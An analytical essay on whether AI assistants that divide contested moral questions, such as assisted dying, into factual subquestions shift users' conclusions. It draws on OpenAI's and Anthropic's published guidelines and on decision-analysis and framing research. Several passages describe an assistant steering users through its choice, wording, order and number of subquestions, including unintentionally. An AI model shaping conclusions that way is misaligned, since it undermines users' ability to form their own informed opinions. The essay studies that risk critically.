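# Does dividing contested questions into factual parts change the conclusions AI assistants lead users to?

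## What it means to divide a contested question, and what assistants are told to do

People put moral and political questions to AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many of these questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree on them partly because their values differ. One example is "Should assisted dying be legal?" In assisted dying, a doctor prescribes or gives a lethal drug to an ill person who has asked to die. Two people can agree about everything that happens where it is legal and still vote differently on whether to allow it.

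An assistant might give an undivided answer, which addresses the original question directly but need not take a side. On assisted dying, for example, the assistant could say that supporters think a dying adult has a right to choose the manner of death and to escape pointless suffering, while opponents think that doctors must not kill and that permitting the choice soon leads to expecting it. It could add that who is right depends on how one weighs choice against the protection of life.

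Or the assistant might divide the question into smaller subquestions, which researchers call decomposition. For assisted dying, the four subquestions might be how often people use it where it is legal, whether the safeguards work, whether anyone pressures vulnerable people into it, and what happens to palliative care (the treatment of pain and distress in serious illness) after the law changes. The assistant reports the evidence on each and closes by telling the user that the final judgment is theirs.

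All four subquestions are factual, meaning that evidence could settle them. A subquestion is evaluative if it asks what matters or how much, such as how heavily a patient's choice should weigh against a doctor's duty not to kill. The distinction is not sharp, because counting cases of pressure requires first deciding whether a daughter's visible exhaustion amounts to pressure, and whether a safeguard "works" depends on the rate of error people will tolerate.

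The natural comparison for a divided answer is a fair undivided answer to the same question. Dividing the question changes people's conclusions if they reach a different conclusion than the undivided answer would have led them to.

### Four choices in any division

Framing means presenting a matter so that some considerations stand out more than others. Anyone who divides a question has at least four chances to frame it, intentionally or not.

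The most obvious choice is which parts to include. The four subquestions above all concern what happens once the law allows assisted dying. They leave out how much suffering remains after the best palliative care, which is also a factual question and one a supporter might well put first. They also leave out whether ending a life can ever be part of medicine, because evidence cannot settle that. Stressing different relevant considerations is called emphasis framing.

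An assistant also chooses how to word each part. Suppose that one death in twenty in some country is an assisted death. An assistant could write that, or it could write that nineteen deaths in twenty happen without assistance. The two statements are logically equivalent, and choosing between them is called equivalence framing. Much rewording also changes the meaning. For example, "How do the safeguards fail?" presupposes that they fail, while "Do the safeguards work?" leaves that open.

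An order effect occurs when earlier questions change the answer to a later one. A user who has just read three paragraphs about pressure on old and disabled people may come to the question of legality in a different mood from one who has just read about untreatable pain.

The last choice is how many parts to divide each consideration into, and it can distort a reader's judgment in two ways. The first is the unpacking effect, in which something seems more likely once its components are listed. "Abuse of the law", for example, may seem more likely when someone lists impatient heirs, hard-pressed hospitals and a mistaken prognosis. The second is splitting bias, in which a reader treats a consideration as more important because it is split into several items. If the risk of abuse takes up three items on a list and personal choice takes up one, a reader who gives every item roughly equal weight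 gives abuse about three times the weight of choice.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

Whether a divided answer is neutral depends on which of three tests is used. An answer is neutral in outcome if users reach the same conclusions as they would from a fair comparison answer. It is neutral in coverage if it gives similar coverage to the considerations each side thinks important. It is neutral by approval if people on opposing sides approve of it about equally.

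An answer can easily be balanced in coverage but not in outcome. Suppose an answer about assisted dying gives supporters and opponents two considerations each, at equal length, but illustrates one of the opponents' points with the story of a man whose heirs pressured him to die sooner. If readers remember only that story, the answer favors the opponents in outcome despite its equal coverage.

Suppose an answer uses the four-part division and the evidence on all four points is reassuring. Supporters like the findings, opponents like seeing their worries taken seriously, and both sides approve of the answer equally. But a reader who

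 started out believing that doctors must never kill may come away believing that the question depends on safety, and that the evidence on safety is reassuring. Conversely, an answer can leave out half of one side's case without changing anyone's conclusion, if its readers made up their minds years ago. Some opponents will also reject any answer that lists the killing of a patient as one consideration among several, however balanced the list is.

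Most people probably care ultimately about outcome. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because someone must first decide which comparison answer is fair.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers have written rules for questions of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 uses a similar example, "Should euthanasia be legal?", to represent moral and ethical questions in general. For such questions, the assistant should usually give relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should say clearly that these are wrong.

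Read literally, OpenAI's rule on moral questions calls for a different kind of division from the one above. It lists laws, norms and cultural perspectives, which are facts about what people permit and believe. It does not mention facts about what happens to patients, such as whether safeguards work. An assistant that followed the rule literally could tell the user where euthanasia is legal and how various religions regard it without discussing the safeguards. The word "including" leaves the list open, so the rule permits the four-part answer without requiring it.

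OpenAI also asks for the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This organises an answer by side, as an undivided answer would, and OpenAI's sample replies are organised that way too. One compares adopting a dog with buying from a breeder, option by option. Another gives one sentence to proponents of affirmative action and one to critics, and a third, on taxing the wealthy, follows the same pattern. Proportional attention is also not quite neutral, because opponents of legal assisted dying would get less room where most of the public favours it. OpenAI does not say whose acceptance counts.

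The sample reply that comes closest to dividing a question is about a personal matter. A user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. In the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant, the assistant says that only the user can decide, then suggests thinking back to when things started to change and what felt different. The assistant leaves the large question with the user and adds a smaller one. A plain "yes" counts as a violation because it answers for the user. Yet the smaller question also steers the user, since asking what still goes well in the relationship would have brought up different memories.

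The rule that bears most directly on the choice of parts forbids the assistant to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the forms such steering can take. Every division is selective, since nobody can include every subquestion, but selection breaks the rule only when it serves an agenda. An assistant might leave out untreatable suffering only because its training texts covered safeguards more. It would have no agenda in any ordinary sense, and the rule does not obviously cover it, even if users reach the same conclusion a deliberate manipulator would have led them to. OpenAI's rule against lying by omission has the same limit, because it covers information that the assistant deliberately withholds.

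One clause of OpenAI's *Model Spec* does address effects on users. Where users expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce "biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions". This would cover a badly chosen set of subquestions, but only if a third party had introduced it. Declining to answer doesn't avoid the problem, since OpenAI calls the refusal to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". Outside the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists asymmetric coverage among the most common forms of bias in the company's models.

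Objectivity is a default that users and developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can do so, to keep the shift visible. It also gives a reason to write such rules down even for very capable models: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics and values. The same reasoning applies to choosing subquestions. A more capable model will know more about how safeguards perform in practice, but that knowledge does not by itself determine whether two of the four subquestions should be about safeguards.

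### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the new version's main headings with those of the previous version, from 18 August. "Seek the truth together", which covered the rules on objectivity and steering, is no longer a top-level heading. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

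The updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise stay objective. None of these three reports mentions the euthanasia example or the ban on selective emphasis, so they do not show whether that wording was kept. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

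Some of the new material still bears on division. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider whether a user would choose differently after learning a relevant fact, noticing a neglected consequence or taking more time to think, and lets it raise such considerations where appropriate. This gives an assistant some licence to bring up subquestions the user never asked. But under the same passage, the model must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also warns, in the part on human agency, against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. That warning could reasonably apply to an assistant that gives four paragraphs of evidence to a user who wanted a short answer on assisted dying.

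The revision also removed most of the detailed style rules, so the form of an answer now depends more on users' preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the general reason for the changes, which is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Choosing subquestions seems to be one of those situations.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

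Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who would rather not hear it.

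This comes closer to a case for dividing questions than OpenAI's rule does, because it treats matters differently depending on whether evidence can settle them. On assisted dying, Claude would have reason to speak plainly about any factual subquestion with a clear answer and to hold back on the rest. But the constitution does not tell Claude to split the question, and an undivided answer that was plain about facts and reticent about values would comply just as well. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms that its holders would recognise and endorse, which is close to neutrality by approval. The constitution's honesty rule covers false impressions that Claude creates intentionally through true statements or selective framing, so it depends on intent, as OpenAI's ban on steering does.

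In November 2025 Anthropic published a list of character traits that it uses in training Claude to be even-handed about politics. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views. The second trait comes closest to neutrality in outcome because it concerns the effect on the user. But "unduly" is vague, and a list of subquestions doesn't look much like rhetoric.

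Wording is the only one of the four choices in a division for which both companies have a direct rule. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells the assistant to avoid subjective terms, and Anthropic prefers neutral ones. OpenAI's rule on proportionate attention bears somewhat on how many parts a consideration gets. In their guidance on contested questions, neither the 2025 *Model Spec* nor Anthropic's constitution tells an assistant which subquestions to pick or how to order them.

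People disagree about how much those unregulated choices affect users' conclusions, and there are three main positions. The first is that separating facts from values is neutral, because the assistant answers only what evidence can answer and leaves the judgment to the user. The second is that dividing a question reframes it, so the choice, wording, order and number of parts push users towards one conclusion while appearing to leave them free to decide. The third is that every answer frames the question, including an undivided one, so an assistant can only try to choose a good framing.

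## The case that separating facts from values is neutral

Many political arguments mix a disagreement about what is true with a disagreement about what matters. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, gives an example from the death penalty debate. The factual claim is "The death penalty has no marginal deterrent effect," meaning roughly that executions prevent no murders that other punishments would not. The value claim is "The death penalty degrades human life." An opponent of executions may well assert both at once, and anyone who then questions the statistics will seem to be questioning the worth of human life.

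People who think separating facts from values is neutral argue that an assistant cannot push users toward a conclusion if it reports only facts. In their view, a user who changes their mind after learning how often safeguards fail was persuaded by the failure rate, not by the assistant.

Some disputes that look like clashes of values are largely about facts. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* examined experts' views on 15 gun policies and found two sharply opposed camps, one permissive and one restrictive. The camps appeared to agree on what gun policy should achieve but disagreed about what the policies would do. The researchers concluded that better evidence on those effects is a necessary step towards consensus. Some members of the public may not share the experts' objectives, for example because they value owning a gun for its own sake. But where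 people share objectives, answering the factual subquestions addresses most of what divides them.

### The Denver bullet dispute

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried this approach on an ongoing dispute and described it in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (*Science*, 1976). Dhami and Mumpower retell the case in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (2018).

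In 1974 the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, complaining that they lacked "stopping effectiveness", the ability to keep a person who has been shot from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected. Opponents said these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries. A law proposed that year, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them.

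Public hearings followed, and each side looked for ballistics experts to support it. Hammond and Adelman thought the debate had gone wrong because everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets. Whether a bullet is a good choice depends on both what it does to a body and what a police bullet ought to do, and the hearings didn't separate these two questions. As a result, policy makers were judging ballistics without the qualifications to do so, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

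Hammond and Adelman first found out from the policy makers that three things mattered to them in a bullet: how well it stopped people, how likely it was to injure them seriously, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. These qualities could be measured, and a US Army laboratory had already begun comparing cartridges by their potential to incapacitate people in 1973, for a federal study called *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*. Finally, Hammond and Adelman gave the three considerations equal weight and combined these weights with the experts' ratings.

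They recommended a bullet that, in their words, "has greater stopping effectiveness and is less apt to cause injury" than the one the police were using. It was also less likely to threaten bystanders. The police department and the City Council accepted the bullet, and the police began using it.

This was a success, because the ratings identified a bullet that was better than the old one on both stopping power and injury, which the public argument had treated as a trade-off. But this also made Denver an easy case. The new bullet was better on all three counts, so it beat the old one however anyone weighed them, and the weights mattered only for choosing among the new candidates. Assisted dying is a harder case because the weights can determine the answer.

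The equal weights were themselves a value judgment, and possibly a lopsided one. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were "almost perfectly confounded", so one could be predicted almost exactly from the other. If the two rose and fell together, equal weights gave about two thirds of the total to what was in effect a single difference between bullets, and one third to stopping people. Merging the two items and keeping the weights equal would have changed this balance without changing any facts.

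Adelman later drew on the case to argue that experts should judge what is or will be, and policy makers should judge what ought to be. In Adelman's view, analysts can build numerical models of both kinds of judgment and combine them, which lets people see what their own values imply.

Hammond's research offered a way to estimate how people weigh information without asking them directly. A researcher has a person judge many cases, then estimates statistically how much each piece of information affected the judgments. In an early test by one of Hammond's students, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A weighted sum fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted that clinician's judgments of the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85. So a simple set of weights can describe how a person combines evidence. But the clinicians were estimating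 something with a known answer, their patients' scores on an IQ test. No such score exists for how much a dying person's choice should count, and people may not have settled weights for a researcher to find.

### Weber and the science court

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic argument for keeping scholarship free of value judgments in 1904, when he became an editor of a leading journal of social science and social policy. Readers associated the journal with the cause of labour, and Weber worried that a partisan slant would blind them to facts they found uncomfortable. He let contributors take political positions and expected the journal to contain both "the statement of ideals" and "the analysis of facts", but he refused to let anyone present the ideals as science.

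Weber's reason was that evidence about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. A scholar can tell people which means would serve their ends, what they would lose by using them and whether their ends conflict, but the choice of ends is up to them. A scholar who promotes an ideal in the name of science claims an authority that science does not have. An assistant could gain the same undue authority if users who trust it on facts also trusted its opinions.

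But Weber also thought that scholars' values inevitably determine which questions they find worth investigating, though he wanted their answers to be free of values. His argument supports an assistant that reports honestly on whether safeguards work, but it doesn't show that asking about safeguards rather than untreatable pain was a neutral choice.

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted government to separate facts from values by using a "science court". He first proposed the idea in 1967 and developed it over the next decade. The court would hear disputes about the science behind public decisions, such as whether a technology was safe. Experts for each side would argue their case and question their opponents before a panel of scientists with no stake in the outcome. The panel would rule on the facts and make no recommendation, leaving the decision to elected officials. The United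 States never established such a court.

In a science court, both sides would help decide which factual claims the court ruled on. An assistant dividing a question picks the subquestions, presents the evidence for each side and judges it alone, with nobody there to object if it leaves out a subquestion.

Even a ruling on facts alone can involve values. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) imagines a science court hearing an opponent of apple juice claim that five gallons per person per year is harmful, which the drink's proponents deny. Mazur notes that showing something has no effect is intrinsically difficult. If the evidence is limited, the judges have to decide whether to treat unproven harm as no harm, and that depends partly on whether they would rather ban a harmless drink or permit a harmful one. Mazur defends a partial separation of facts from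 values as good enough.

### Probabilities and utilities

Decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a more exact way to separate facts from values. It describes a choice using probabilities, which measure how likely each outcome is, and utilities, which measure how good or bad each outcome would be for the person deciding. An option's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Experts can supply the probabilities without knowing the utilities.

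MacCoun gives a simple version for deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Accepting a false hypothesis is a false positive, and rejecting a true one is a false negative. Let u(FP) and u(FN) stand for how much the decider wants to avoid each error, and let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × u(FP), and rejecting it carries an expected cost of p × u(FN). Accepting is therefore better whenever p is above the threshold

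p* = u(FP) / (u(FN) + u(FP)).

Suppose two people agree that there is an 80% chance that the safeguards on assisted dying would work, and each wants it legalised only if they would. One thinks that legalising it with bad safeguards would be as serious a mistake as banning it when the safeguards would have worked, so their threshold for legalising is 50% and they vote for the law. The other thinks that wrongly legalising it would be nine times as bad as wrongly banning it, so their threshold is 90% and they vote against. They agree on the facts, and more evidence would lead them to vote the same way only if it moved the probability above 90% or below 50%.

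MacCoun calls the choice of threshold "a policy decision, not just a scientific decision". An assistant that says "the safeguards work" has therefore chosen a threshold for the user, who could choose it themselves if the assistant instead reported the probability or the rate at which safeguards fail. Under the formula, people's values can justify demanding more evidence before acting, but not reading the same study as strong when it helps their side and weak when it doesn't.

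Some philosophers reply that no finding is free of values, because scientists have to weigh the consequences of error before they accept any hypothesis. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, answers that this argument relies on a model of science as null hypothesis testing, a statistical procedure for deciding whether to reject a hypothesis. MacGillivray thinks this model fits risk assessment poorly, and defends value-neutral assessment. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, likewise attribute much of the poor use of science in policy to neglect of the available methods for coping with uncertainty.

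Reporting probabilities addresses much of the objection, but not all of it, because someone still had to decide what counts as a failure. MacCoun concedes that many social science topics mix disputes about truth with conflicts of interest so thoroughly that facts and values are hard to separate.

### The version for AI assistants

In its first Model Spec, published in 2024, OpenAI told the assistant not to have "personal opinions or an agenda to change the user's perspective" and, as another default, not to try to change anyone's mind. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz thought that expressing no opinions might be a reasonable default but found the rule about changing minds odd, since it is good when information changes someone's mind.

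A reader who commented on that review proposed separating facts from values instead of presenting both sides. The model would identify which of its statements were empirical claims and which were value judgments, especially where values conflict, and would favour advice on what to do if you hold a given value. The reader dismissed the habit of writing something persuasive and then adding that users may believe what they like. The proposal was a blog comment, not a worked-out theory, but an assistant following it would have to do more than give the four-part answer on assisted dying. It would add that the evidence on safeguards cannot change your conclusion if you think doctors must never kill, but matters a great deal if you would accept a law with a low enough rate of error.

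The main moral argument for this approach is that it respects the user's autonomy. The user will vote on the law or face the illness, and knowing more about palliative care does not entitle an assistant to say how much a person's choice should count. An assistant also talks to so many people that giving them all its own verdict could shift a whole electorate's values in one direction, which no single human adviser could do. Separate findings are also easier to dispute, because a user can accept the evidence on palliative care, doubt the evidence on safeguards, and see how that doubt affects the conclusion.

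Most of this argument is against giving verdicts, though, and a fair answer that doesn't divide the question can also leave the decision entirely to the user. The advantage of dividing the question is that the user can check the evidence piece by piece. Researchers have also studied breaking a task into parts as a remedy for biased judgment, although MacCoun warns that none of the remedies they have studied is certain to work.

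### What the view commits its holders to

A divided answer is neutral in outcome only if its parts are complete enough that nothing left out would have changed the user's mind. Denver's list of three considerations came from policy makers. It did not cover opponents' complaint that the new bullets were outlawed, except to the extent that they were outlawed because of the injuries they caused. Completeness is harder still for an assistant, which is answering a stranger and may lack information about what that person would find decisive. Even complete answers settle the original question only under certain conditions.

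The user also has to supply the weights. In Denver, Hammond and Adelman asked policy makers what mattered and put explicit weights on it, so anyone who disliked the weights could object. The four-part answer on assisted dying contains no questions for the user. It ends by leaving the final judgment to them, on the assumption that they will weigh the parts by their own values rather than by how many paragraphs each one received. OpenAI's 2024 rules encouraged clarifying questions in conversation, but "to reduce ambiguity about the task", not to find out what the user cares about. Before reporting any evidence on assisted dying, an assistant could easily ask whether the user thinks a doctor may ever end a patient's life. A user who says no has little need for four paragraphs on how the law works in practice.

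Finally, users would have to endorse the result if they saw how the assistant reached it, including which subquestions it had considered and dropped. In Denver, the police department and the City Council endorsed the bullet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the minority groups had the most reason to object to how the question had been divided, but Dhami and Mumpower do not report whether these groups endorsed the bullet.

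## The case that dividing a question reframes it

Critics of dividing questions think that a divided answer routinely replaces the question a person asked with several related ones, and that the person then reaches a conclusion about those instead. For example, someone in Denver who cared most about whether the new bullets were outlawed could accept every one of the experts' ratings and still think that Hammond and Adelman had answered the wrong question. The critics make four arguments, and it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the rest.

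### Choosing the parts

The four-part division of the assisted-dying question is one of many possible divisions. Another might have three parts: who may decide when a life ends, what doctors owe their patients, and what the law implies about the people who qualify for it. All three are evaluative, but an assistant could still report facts under each.

Suppose the evidence from some country is reassuring on all four factual subquestions. Few people use the law, nearly every case follows the rules, investigators find little sign of pressure, and spending on palliative care has risen. A reader with no settled view would probably lean towards legalisation. Under the rival division, the assistant might report that in most legal systems a victim's consent is no defence to murder, that the Hippocratic oath forbids doctors to give anyone a deadly drug, and that some organisations of disabled people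 think these laws imply that disabled people's lives are worth less. The same reader would probably lean against legalisation. All of these statements can be true at once, and the assistant gives no opinion of its own in either answer.

The rival division could also favour supporters of legalisation. Under the same three headings, an assistant could report that in many countries an adult may refuse a ventilator and die, that many modern versions of the oath leave out the ban on deadly drugs, and that some disabled people campaign for legalisation. So whoever divides a question chooses both the subquestions and what to report under each.

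Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that nobody can avoid choosing among facts on a complicated subject. Climate change can be described as a problem of energy, public health, farming or biodiversity, and each description draws on different knowledge. Nobody can combine all the relevant facts into a complete picture, so where causes aren't simple or well established, "all uses of facts are selective". Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity", meaning there are enough sound facts to support several competing views. This problem would remain even if nobody deliberately distorted the facts.

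The best reply is that an assistant could find out which considerations people on each side think decisive and cover all of them, perhaps by combining the two divisions into one answer with seven parts. Readers also bring their own considerations, so an opponent who believes that doctors must never kill won't forget that just because an answer left it out.

That reply deals with the worst omissions, but someone still has to decide where to stop, and a seven-part answer with four parts on practice and three on principle puts more emphasis on practice. Researchers have used experiments on emphasis framing to study how much a given selection influences readers.

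### Duties and rights

If every subquestion is factual, arguments from principle can't appear. In the debate over assisted dying, no statistic could confirm or refute "doctors must not kill their patients" or "a dying person has a right to choose", because these are claims about duties and rights. The supporters' argument from suffering and the opponents' argument from abuse convert easily into factual subquestions, so both sides keep only their arguments from consequences.

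An assistant can't avoid this problem by reporting how many people believe that doctors must not kill, because that turns a claim about what doctors owe their patients into one about public opinion. Someone who accepts the duty would accept it even if nobody else did.

A sample reply in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 shows how little space an answer can give to moral principles. The user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, and the approved reply has seven sentences. Five are about economic or social effects, such as money for public services, lost investment and capital flight. One argues that the tax is fair because wealthier people are better able to contribute. The last names both economic impact and fairness as things to balance. The only objections a reader would learn are about the tax's effects. The reply omits the view of many opponents that people are entitled to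 keep what they earn, however well the government would spend it.

This is weaker evidence against dividing questions than it seems, because the reply leans towards consequences even though it is undivided, presenting one side and then the other. OpenAI's sample reply on affirmative action leans towards principles instead. Both of its arguments are about fairness, and neither mentions any effect on students or employers. Writers of undivided answers may habitually leave out principles, but they can choose to include them, whereas a purely factual division excludes them because its rule allows only factual subquestions.

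Some people decide the matter by the missing principle. Psychologists have studied these principles under the name "protected values". *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines them as values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Lim and Baron give the example of a person who, when asked how many species we should let die out each year, says none, under any circumstances.

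The threshold formula from decision analysis shows how such a value limits the effect of evidence. As the harm someone attributes to wrongly legalising assisted dying grows without limit, their threshold for supporting legalisation approaches 100%, and no realistic amount of evidence on safeguards can reach it. This understates the difficulty, because the person may object to the killing itself, however well the safeguards work.

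Baron and Spranca propose that protected values come from rules about actions, and that people who hold them care about taking part in a wrong as well as about its results. If so, these people should be fairly insensitive to quantity and should feel bound by the rule whatever others do. Both tendencies were associated with resistance to trade-offs in five studies, according to RAND's summary of *Protected Values*. In an example of the second tendency from Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), people with a protected value for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference. Someone with a similar rule against doctors killing may consider it irrelevant whether abuse occurs in one case in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

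Ilana Ritov and Baron also found, in *Protected values and omission bias*, that people with protected values were more biased against harmful acts than against harmful omissions. Many people judge giving a patient a lethal drug more harshly than not starting a treatment that would have kept the patient alive, even though a table of outcomes records a death in both cases.

The best reply comes from the same line of research, which suggests that people hold these values less firmly than they say. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 actions and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students answered "never" 57% of the time. For example, 64% said that no benefit could justify doctors removing dying patients' organs without consent. The interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make the actions acceptable. They managed to for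 about half of their "never" answers, but changed only about 10% of those answers. In later experiments, people were less likely to express a protected value when the harm was small or improbable. Baron and Leshner conclude that such values are "labile and amenable to challenge".

Other findings count against the idea that people with protected values ignore consequences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of asking about trade-offs. People with protected values seemed less sensitive to quantity than others when asked one way, as in earlier research, but more sensitive when asked the other way. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people may refuse a trade-off when they can avoid doing harm altogether, but want to accept it when they have to do some harm either way. Evidence about consequences may therefore be useful even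 to people who start by saying consequences don't matter.

But this reply also partly supports the critics. The interviewer nudged the students by telling them that some of their answers might not be "really protected values". If a prompt like that can change even a tenth of the answers, four paragraphs of evidence about outcomes might change some too, which is what worries the critics. A better remedy is to add an evaluative subquestion, such as whether a doctor may ever end a patient's life, so that the division is no longer purely factual.

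### Value judgments inside the facts

Separating facts from values requires stating the facts without evaluating anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that this is often impossible. His main example was the word "cruel". Telling a parent that a teacher is very cruel both describes the teacher's behavior and criticizes the teacher. "Safe", "abuse", "pressure" and "vulnerable" work in much the same way. Calling a law safe means both that few things go wrong under it and that this number is acceptable.

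The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought one could split words like "safe" and "cruel" into a description and an evaluation. An assistant could follow Hare by dropping "safe" and reporting that inspectors found missing paperwork in, say, 2% of cases. Putnam answered that people often cannot tell what a word like "cruel" covers unless they understand why cruelty is bad, so they could not apply it to a new case from a list of behaviours alone.

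Hare's method works well for questions about the paperwork in assisted dying, but less well for questions about whether patients were pressured. Suppose a man asks to die because he doesn't want to be a burden on his children. Whether a researcher records this as pressure may depend on whether they consider it a decent motive or a sign of neglect. The assistant could quote the man's reason instead of classifying it, but it can't do that for a thousand patients.

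Even a simple count can depend on a judgment of this kind. Sarewitz gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, when George W. Bush won Florida's certified count by 537 votes out of almost six million. More than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show no vote for president or more than one. In an unofficial recount of these ballots sponsored by the *Miami Herald*, either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid vote. Evidence could not determine whether a ballot should count when the voter's intention was clear but the machine had not fully punched the hole.

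How much evidence is enough can also depend on values. The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this in 1953. He argued that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, how much we require should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

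Reporting a probability instead of a verdict leaves much of this judgment to the reader, as MacCoun's formula showed. But Rudner argued that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas added that scientists face inductive risk well before they have a probability to report. One example was a study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Over twelve years, different pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist more worried about missing a cancer than raising a false alarm has reason to call a borderline growth malignant. A reader who sees only the final tumour rate cannot reverse that decision.

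The reply to both Rudner and Douglas is that scientists can report borderline cases as borderline and leave more of the judgment to others. A dispute Sarewitz describes suggests this can work. Oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across long distances in the ocean, but biologists and environmentalists feared the sound would harm whales. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and could neither confirm harm to marine mammals nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their opposition.

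Sarewitz tells the story to show that scientists' disciplines influence how they judge risks. But it also shows that a report can describe the evidence and let readers apply their own thresholds. The value judgments that remain after careful reporting may be small. If a stricter definition of missing paperwork raised the rate from 2% to 3%, few people would change their minds about assisted dying.

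### Arguing about evidence instead of values

Sarewitz mainly argues that a dispute over values can last longer once people treat it as a dispute over facts. Each side can find sound evidence for its position, so more research gives both sides more to argue with and leaves their disagreement about values unresolved.

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is one of Sarewitz's cases. The US government planned to bury nuclear waste there. The site's safety depended partly on how fast water seeped through the rock, since water could corrode the containers and carry radioactive material away. In the early 1980s hydrologists first estimated a rate of 4 to 10 millimetres a year, then lowered it to between 0.1 and 1. Studies over the next 12 years supported the lower range, which made the site dry enough to meet federal safety standards. The Department of Energy, which wanted the project to go ahead, sponsored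 this research.

Under outside pressure, the department then drilled a tunnel to sample the rock directly. Water 300 metres below the surface contained isotopes from Cold War bomb tests, so it had taken less than 50 years to get there. Seven outside experts put the likely rate at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Attempts to repeat the isotope measurements gave inconsistent results. Twenty years of research seemed only to have made scientists less certain. In July 2002 President Bush nonetheless signed a resolution that let the department apply for a licence to build the site. Sarewitz attributes this to the Republicans' control of national government, not to any finding about water. Congress ended the project's funding in 2011.

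In other disputes, the official rules exclude people's real reasons. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict trade in genetically modified food only on the basis of scientific assessments of risk. But Sarewitz reports that in many European countries, most people surveyed said they would not buy such food even if it were safe, cheaper and good for the environment. They distrusted the companies that sold it and worried about what it would do to European farming. The trade rules require opponents with these concerns to argue about risk instead. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the related complaint that scientific debates often stand in for political ones but are open only to experts with the right credentials.

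Something similar could happen with an assistant. A user who believes doctors must never kill might ask whether assisted dying should be legal, receive four paragraphs about how the law works in practice, and spend half an hour disputing the figures on palliative care. The assistant could answer every point accurately without the user's moral objection ever coming up.

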